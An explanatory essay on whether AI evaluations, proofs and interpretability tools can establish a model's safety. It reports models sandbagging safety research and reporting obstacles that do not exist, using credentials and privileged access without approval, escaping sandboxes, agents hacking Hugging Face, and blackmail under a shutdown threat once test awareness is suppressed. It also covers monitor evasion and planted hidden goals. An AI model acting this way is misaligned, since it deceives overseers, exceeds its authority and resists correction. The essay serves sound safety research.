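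Astra's zeros are harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that the hacking exercise had only two planted targets, and that a zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority. In a broader test, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company. It found that Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, though it received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct. Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra could carry out software supply-chain attacks in simulation. That finding is about ability, but it means a lapse by Astra could do more harm.

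Developers now use AI to search for faults too. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, see how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 covered about 2,300 sessions and some 30 measures, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic also uses Petri, its automated auditing tool, to compare its models with those of other companies. An auditor that varies its approach can find faults that a fixed list of questions would miss, although the model may still detect that it is being audited.

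Before OpenAI made Astra models widely available inside the company as coding agents, it also put them through alignment tests that could block their use, and then through a period of restricted use. According to its system card, the later GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

### What they missed

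In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it.

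OpenAI built the hacking exercise with planted targets after this incident, so it had no test for the fault until the fault had caused harm. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report likewise described greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

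thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that Astra, when doing safety research, was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then ran a controlled test that presented the same kind of programming task either as safety research or as work on AI abilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety version and about 16% on the abilities version. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

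Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that this was a strategy. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. He may well be right, and that would make the fault less sinister, but a developer relying on the model for safety research would still unknowingly get worse research. People who knew what good work looked like found the problem after the monitors missed it. They could then measure it by changing only the description of the task, much as the CoinRun researchers had moved the coin.

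### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A little arithmetic shows how awareness weakens a clean record. Suppose that an untrustworthy system misbehaves one time in ten when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is

$$\big(1 - 0.1\,(1-a)\big)^{100}$$

Suppose also that a trustworthy system would always pass, and that the developer began by thinking the two equally likely.

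| Share of tests recognised | Chance that the untrustworthy system passes all 100 | Chance that a system which passed is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |

With no awareness, 100 clean tests are nearly conclusive. With 99% awareness, they barely change the developer's initial estimate, and with 100% awareness, the case Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers, they would not change it at all. But a single act of misconduct would identify the untrustworthy system in every row of the table.

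Real failures are less decisive than that, because a friendly system can make mistakes, and a model may fail a test because it misinterpreted it. Hsu and Arnesen's six models behaved worse in tests than in use. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a system will behave that way in some circumstances, but much weaker evidence of how often it will.

The asymmetry makes good test results difficult to interpret. METR found Sol's obvious cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A test before release can't distinguish such models from ones that have improved, so METR asks for deeper access to developers' internal systems.

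Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on over 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a model. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated.

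Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, yet its awareness score in Anthropic's audits was 36%, almost the same as Mythos 5.1's 35%. If awareness explained the whole fall, the two models should have behaved more alike. The comparison is rough, because the awareness scores come from different tests, and the experiment with the added line suggests that awareness matters more in the newest model.

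### Do the checks add up?

Developers accept most of this but say they don't rely on any one test. In its December post, OpenAI describes how three methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. Fixed tests allow fair comparisons between models but cover only known faults. Monitoring real work reveals faults that nobody thought to test for but may miss rare ones. Auditor agents search for rare faults, but in artificial settings. Anthropic gives a similar answer in its 2026 Risk Report. According to Business Standard, Anthropic is making tests more realistic by starting them from real internal transcripts, and it intends to keep several parallel lines of argument because its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

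Monitoring a model in use adds to what tests can show, because a model doing real work has less reason to think about tests. When OpenAI reviewed a sample of ChatGPT use, it confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. Monitoring also covers the behaviour that the tests were meant to predict.

However, several checks are much stronger than one only if they don't fail together. Butler and Finelli found this difficulty with programs that vote. Much of today's monitoring and many measurements of test awareness depend on reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra could underperform without being noticed when researchers told it to, and the monitors sometimes missed certain kinds of sabotage that researchers asked it to carry out. These tests measured what Astra can do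 on request, and OpenAI reports that without such instructions it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if a model stopped writing down its reasoning about tests, both the monitors and the measurements of awareness would become less reliable.

Releasing a model in stages means a small group of users can discover a fault while the damage is limited, as OpenAI's staff did with the model for long tasks. This works for faults that appear early and often. It protects much less against faults that appear only when a system has the means to do great harm, because the early stages exist to withhold those means. OpenAI doesn't claim that its methods are a guarantee, and it expects that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

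## Can a trained network be proved safe?

A system that behaves well only under test can fool a tester. A correct proof prevents this because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. To prove something about a network, people need a complete description of it, an exact specification, and an argument short enough for a person or a computer to finish.

Describing the network is the easy part, because anyone who has the weights can write it out as a formula, with some allowance for how computers round numbers. Most of the theoretical debate is about how long the proof would be, but for friendliness, specifying what to prove is the bigger problem.

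### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 as showing that nobody can verify an AI. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

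No checker can correctly label every program safe or unsafe. For any checker, someone could write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. If the checker answers "safe", the program deletes the user's files. If it answers "unsafe", the program prints "hello" and stops. Either way, the checker is wrong. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of argument to AI.

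The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is trivial to prove that a program that only prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about arbitrary AIs, and conclude that people should build AIs from parts and operations already proved sound.

Some individual programs are hard to prove things about, even when they are only a few lines long. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1. Nobody has yet proved that all of them do, although Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof.

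A fixed network that reads inputs of $L$ bits has only $2^L$ possible inputs. In principle a computer could try them all, but as with the combination lock, that would usually take far too long. Putting the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, can remove the guarantee that it will stop. Melo and colleagues point out that limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee.

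But a proof can cover every case without trying each one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions, to show that a finite problem can be too large to check case by case. Yet anyone can prove that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one, because each diagonal step keeps it on the same colour. Whether a proof about a network is feasible depends on whether people can find regularities like this one.

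### Proofs about aircraft networks

Researchers have proved useful properties of small trained networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network receives another aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

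Katz and colleagues tested whether the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The specification defines "near" as between 250 and 400 feet away, and replaces the other words with limits on angles and speeds. "Strong right" must get the lowest score for every combination of inputs within those limits. Katz and colleagues proved several such properties, including that the network always advises carrying on if the other aircraft is far enough away.

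The difficulty comes from the network's units. Most of the network is simple linear arithmetic, but each of these units applies a function called ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A unit is "on" if it passes a positive number along unchanged, and "off" if it turns a negative number into zero. Once we know which units are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers can solve quickly. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the same group, explains that $n$ units have $2^n$ on-off patterns, and that in the worst case a solver has to examine them all. Each aircraft network has 300 units, so it has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

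The Reluplex method avoids most of this work. It first ignores the ReLU rule and solves the linear part. It then repairs the units that break the rule, and considers "on" and "off" separately only for units that keep breaking it. Many units do not matter for a given property, so Katz and colleagues could handle networks about ten times larger than anyone had before. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

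Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no such method is likely to be fast on every network. They showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a ReLU network that gives a certain output for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly check any network for such an input would also solve all the puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

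This hardness result and the aircraft proofs come from the same paper. They don't conflict, because the aircraft networks were not among the hardest cases. Nobody knows how typical those networks are of much larger ones, and a language model with billions of weights is very different from a network with 300 units.

### Three claims that alignment is unprovable

The three recent papers below draw much stronger conclusions from results like these. Reviewers accepted the shorter version of the Reluplex paper for a leading verification conference, but these three are preprints that list no journal or conference, so readers have to check the arguments themselves.

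In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that it is logically impossible for machine learning to produce AI that is both safe and highly capable, and offers five mathematical arguments. One is that verifying safety is coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances", which makes it roughly as hard as proving that a logical formula is always true. But the detailed proof covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits. There are $2^m$ possible inputs, so a tolerance that small doesn't allow even one bad input.

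Yao's proof implies that practical safety requirements, such as one error in a billion, fall outside the hard region for sufficiently complex systems, although Yao argues that they fall inside it. One in a billion is below the proof's limit of $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is 29 or less, and then there are at most 537 million inputs, so a computer can try them all. For larger systems, one in a billion is above the limit. By the $3/n$ rule, about three billion random tests with no errors would support that error rate, which is expensive but possible.

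Yao also argues that robustly safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible networks, so training would essentially never find one. Yao calls a network safe if its distance from dangerous behaviour is at least some margin, and assumes that this distance changes continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, a network with twice the required margin stays safe under any small enough change to its weights. If any such network exists, the safe networks around it therefore fill some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

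A third argument relies on counting behaviours and assuming that exactly one is safe. For yes-or-no answers to four-bit inputs, that makes one safe behaviour in 65,536. The fraction is this small because of the assumption. If safety required particular answers to only two of the 16 inputs, a quarter of all behaviours would be safe.

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, a complete checker never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable checker's running time stays manageable as systems grow.

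Part of the case rests on Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness result, though Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models because they have finite precision and limited inputs. The other part is that, as with the doorkeeper's tests, a checker can't distinguish between two systems that differ only on inputs it hasn't tried.

Agarwal's point about testing is valid, but the proof assumes the checker can only try inputs, so it doesn't apply to someone who reasons from the weights.

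Agarwal's definition of alignment is also too general to support a conclusion about alignment specifically. It allows any score that depends only on a system's outputs, so the theorems apply equally to sorting a list. No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, yet Agarwal opens with sorting as a case where people have a proof that covers every possible list.

Even if we accept the three-way conflict, makers can often give up completeness, the requirement that the checker recognise every safe system. They need only one safe system that it recognises, and they can discard the rest. Similarly, an airline can accept an inspector who rejects some sound designs, as long as he never passes an unsound one and eventually passes something.

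Gumbau Mezquita concedes in a June 2026 preprint that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle. The preprint's impossibility result is about a certificate that covers all possible finite hardware configurations at once, which is much more than the makers of one machine need.

Gumbau Mezquita then argues that no algorithm can tell in advance whether an arbitrary self-rewriting AI will still be safe after its next rewrite. The argument applies Rice's theorem to rewriting, but it assumes that the rewriting procedure makes at least one safe system unsafe. A robot arm could keep learning new movements indefinitely behind a speed limiter that its updates can't change, and its makers could prove that it will never exceed the limit. Gumbau Mezquita is right that such restrictions sacrifice generality, but the loss may be small.

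### Hard for which networks?

Critics of these papers usually say that worst-case results don't matter much in practice. Yao replies that the worst case matters most, because a capable AI with bad goals will search for the rare situations where its safeguards fail. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) likewise argues that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases.

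Both are right that a guarantee should cover the worst inputs, but the complexity results are about the networks that are hardest to verify. A proof about one aircraft network covers every input in its range, and it can exist even if the same thing can't be proved about every other network. Makers have to verify only the network they plan to use, and they can choose it partly because it is easy to verify.

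This answer doesn't help someone who trains a network for performance alone and then asks for a proof. Yao's most worrying example is of this kind. A program could contain a trigger protected by cryptography, so that even someone who reads all the code can't work out which input sets it off. The trigger resembles a combination lock that stores only a scrambled version of its combination, so taking the lock apart doesn't reveal how to open it. A sound checker could not certify such a program. If training often produced networks that were just as hard to analyse, even without a hidden trigger, the checker could certify almost none of them.

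### How understanding shortens a proof

A tiny network shows why understanding can help. Its input $x$ is any number from 0 to 1, two units both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always zero because the two units always have the same value.

A common automatic method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each unit and then combines the ranges. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the output lies between $0 - 1$ and $1 - 0$:

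$$-1 \le \text{output} \le 1$$

That is true but nearly useless, because the method has lost the information that both units compute the same thing. Someone who notices that they do can prove in one line that the output is exactly zero.

Brute force can make up for some of the lost information. If we cut the range of $x$ into $k$ equal pieces and calculate the bounds for each piece, the output lies between $-1/k$ and $1/k$. A thousand pieces give bounds of plus or minus 0.001. But a network with ten inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, would need $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, calculations.

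Agarwal used interval bounds to try to prove that a network with 32 ReLU units and two inputs outputs at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of that region and failed from 64% upwards. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. This is better evidence that interval bounds are crude than for Agarwal's conclusion that the three virtues conflict, since Reluplex had already handled networks with 300 units. The property may also have been false for some inputs, because the trained network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of inputs.

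In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested the link between understanding and proof length on trained networks. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The researchers worked out how one of the networks found the largest number. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input affects the result. This network gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so the largest number dominated. It then copied the number that got the most attention. The same explanation fitted the other 150 networks.

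They used this knowledge to devise 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. The table shows four of them, with averages over all 151 networks.

| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million possible inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
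| The same, without one mathematical refinement | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Using some understanding of the networks made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using more understanding made the proof shorter still, but the guarantee became much weaker because the explanation wasn't exact. The networks also contained small irregular contributions that looked like noise, and a proof has to assume that anything unexplained does as much damage as possible.

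Worst-case noise can be much larger than typical noise. Suppose 100 unexplained contributions to an output might each push it up or down by 0.01. If the pushes are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all 100 pushing the same way has to allow for a total of 1. Such errors compound across the parts of a network, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle to short proofs.

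The proofs use no theory of intelligence, only a mechanistic understanding that the researchers gained after training. That counts against the idea that nothing can be proved about a system built by search because nobody designed it. But finding the largest of four numbers is a task that is very easy to specify and explain. A guarantee of average accuracy is also too weak for safety, since a system that is right 95% of the time could still fail in the few cases that matter most.

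### Building things so that people can check them

Software engineers can prove something about a program more easily if they write it with the proof in mind. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others may do). In 2009 its developers finished proving that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. To keep it manageable, the developers avoided some features of the C language and simplified the kernel's design. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly.

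Nobody could have done this with an arbitrary kernel of the same size. The developers didn't write the fastest kernel they could and then look for a proof. An AI company that followed their example would accept limits on how it builds its systems, and perhaps worse performance, so that it could check them.

One way to prove safety doesn't require examining the network. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs a judge program on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the filter substitutes a safe default. The whole system then always satisfies the judge, however the network works. The same idea would work for a lift with a trained controller. If a simple circuit cuts power to the motor whenever the doors are open, engineers need to understand only that circuit to prove that the lift never moves with its doors open.

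So people can prove some safety properties of a system without a causal understanding of the black box inside it, provided they can state those properties exactly and control every route by which the box acts. A filter has to judge sequences of outputs as well as single ones because, as Großmann notes, people can combine individually safe answers to obtain harmful information.

For friendliness, the value of the proof then depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. If the judge is a network trained to recognise harm from examples, the proof shows only that the system satisfies that network. The makers would still have to find out whether the network had learned to recognise harm or something that accompanied harm in training, like the clouds in the story of the tanks.

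### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

The best-known plan for making proof central to AI safety is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024. Großmann summarises the plan as having three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification. Also in 2024, ARIA, a British government research agency, launched the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

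The plan is attractive because it doesn't require people to understand the AI. They would have to trust the verifier, the specification and the world model. A verifier can be a fairly small program that people can take their time checking. Großmann's objection concerns the specification and the world model.

An accurate model of the world is a great deal to ask for outside narrow settings. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most $\varepsilon$ if the world model is right, and suppose there is a probability $\delta$ that the model leaves out something important. Then the makers can claim only that

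$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, the total risk is still about 1%. A better proof would barely reduce it, because nearly all of it comes from the model.

Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind to each other. The work may be harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new disease later turned out to depend on a very similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous. Nobody could have put that fact in the world model, since the disease might not have existed at the time.

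Writing the specification is harder still. Großmann points out that people disagree about values, that their values change, and that AI may itself change them. An AI could also follow a user's instructions, intentions or interests, and these can conflict. For example, a patient's request for a larger dose of painkillers may be against her interests.

Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, but that, paradoxically, they would need examples covering all the rules to make the system safe. If this argument ruled out training a safe system, it would also rule out training a network to recognise cats. Nobody can write down the rules for that, yet networks learn it from examples that don't cover every cat. The argument is much stronger against proving a system safe, because a proof requires a written definition of the property being proved.

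Some useful specifications are possible despite disagreement about values. People who disagree about politics and religion can agree that an AI should not copy itself to other computers, and engineers can define that far more precisely than "harmless". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 suggests another specification, that agents under test can't connect to any computer outside an approved list. A proof of this would depend on the hardware and the list, but wouldn't require anyone to know what the agents wanted.

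The same method is not enough when the AI has to talk to people. An AI that gives medical or political advice can do great harm through a channel its makers have to leave open, and nobody has an exact rule that separates harmful advice from good. To guard against that kind of harm, people would need evidence about what the AI is trying to do.

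## Can interpretability supply the understanding after training?

Interpretability researchers look for that evidence inside trained networks. If they learn to read a network's goals reliably, developers can build the network first and check its goals afterwards. Developers would then not need a theory of intelligence first, so this is the main reply to people who think they do.

### Finding signals inside a network

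A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces activations, a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment, and passes them to the next layer. The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a formula that researchers fit to detect one particular thing.

Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run the model on statements that they have labelled, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

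$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for false statements and negative for true ones. If each list had only two numbers, true statements might give (1, 3) and (2, 4), and false ones (3, 1) and (4, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first would separate them, and a new statement at (5, 2) would count as false.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) cites research of this kind showing that language models encode the geographical positions of cities. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple, boring and actually work. But researchers need labelled examples of whatever they want a probe to detect, so they cannot build one for a goal that nobody has imagined.

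Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They address a problem Amodei describes, that most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could store three concepts as three arrows spaced evenly round a circle. At least one neuron would respond to more than one concept, but the concepts would be easy to tell apart if only one was active at a time.

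A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the arrows. It approximates the activations as a sum

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

in which each $d_i$ is a direction, or "feature", and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training reduces the error of the approximation and also penalises the use of many features at once, so that only a few are active for any given text. A person or another AI then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. Anthropic found one feature for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent.

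Researchers can also trace the steps of a model's calculation with an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one input, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Amodei's example is a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". However, Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

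### Why a matching signal is not enough

A probe can be right every time and still detect something the network never uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a signal to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The CoinRun agent's critic would have misled researchers in a similar way.

Researchers find out whether a signal matters by changing it. If $v$ is a direction of length one, they can strengthen it or remove it:

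$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The first is called steering and the second ablation. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept producing text about the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Swapping one internal pattern for another is a more precise test. Anthropic's researchers asked its model Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude answered questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so the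 later steps must all have used the same pattern.

Interventions can mislead too, because they may push a network into a state it would never enter by itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and found that the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

### The words a model is ready to use

The researchers found the patterns for "spider" and "France" with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens picks out the words that a model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them.

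For a single text, calculus gives the effect that a small change in the activations at one layer would have on the final layer, from which the model computes its next word. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over 1,000 texts, and over the current and later positions in each text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

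Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$. A pattern might make the word "orange" more likely in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, but a pattern that does so on average across many texts probably has to do with oranges. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and list the highest-scoring words.

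In one test, researchers told Claude to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

The patterns that the lens picks out account for no more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity at any layer, but they have a large effect on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues divided the pattern for each of many concepts into the part that the lens captures, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in one of the two parts from the pattern for a different choice. Swapping in the lens part put the new choice among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest of the pattern.

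Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, he says he is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but is less sure about the original paper's finer details.

The same experiments showed that the lens misses some of Claude's processing. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the patterns that the lens reads. Claude then identified the language as French, and its example of a famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish, because writing Spanish is so well practised that it doesn't depend on those patterns.

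Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misconduct might bypass them as well. This weakens an argument, quoted by Reis and La Cava, that a deceptive model may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. The argument is plausible for a model that works out a new lie, but less so for one whose training has rewarded the same lie thousands of times, much as a salesman may recite a false claim without thinking about it.

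### Switching off the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to test how far a model's good behaviour depended on evaluation awareness. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The scenario tempts the model to blackmail the executive, which some earlier Claude models did.

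Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, before the model had written anything. So the researchers removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", and ran the scenario again.

| | Unaltered model | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
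| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The difference is unlikely to be luck. By the $3/n$ rule, 180 clean runs put the unaltered model's rate below about 1.7% if the runs were independent, but they used only six versions of the scenario, so the true limit is less certain. The unaltered model's perfect record had given no hint of this behaviour, so examiners who couldn't change the internals would have missed something important.

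In the other 93% of runs, the altered model still refused, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspecting a test. The 7% figure isn't an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office, because removing the patterns for words like "scenario" and "experiment" may have affected its judgement in other ways. Those words have uses beyond spotting tests.

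With this method, a tester can try to stop the model from using signs that it is being tested, instead of having to hide them all. She may not need an elaborate tool. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to earlier work by Anthropic on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. But she first has to find the signals the model uses. If it recognised tests in a way the lens can't detect, it would go on recognising them.

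### Searching for goals that researchers planted

Gurnee and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Researchers use "auditing games" to test whether an examiner can discover a goal without knowing it in advance. Some of them plant a hidden goal or habit in a model, and others try to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise at Anthropic in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to believe that the programs that score its answers during training have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Amodei says some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

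Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same model. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted goal. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count. Most words on the list were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", and someone who didn't know what to look for could easily have missed "reward" and "bias".

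The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer programming work. When they asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers and made its answer begin with "I", the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The lens showed no such sign on requests unrelated to programming, so an examiner who had scanned the model only during conversation would have passed it.

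People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained the behaviours in with either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

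| The investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read the model's internals. They beat ordinary chat only when another AI supplied a wide variety of prompts. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

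These figures support an older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. There were exceptions where looking inside the model clearly helped. In one, the model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, but in 8 of 16 when it used a sparse autoencoder, which let it find features for AI governance. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

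Some of the failures were the fault of the investigator, Haiku 4.5. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the format of programming contests, an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

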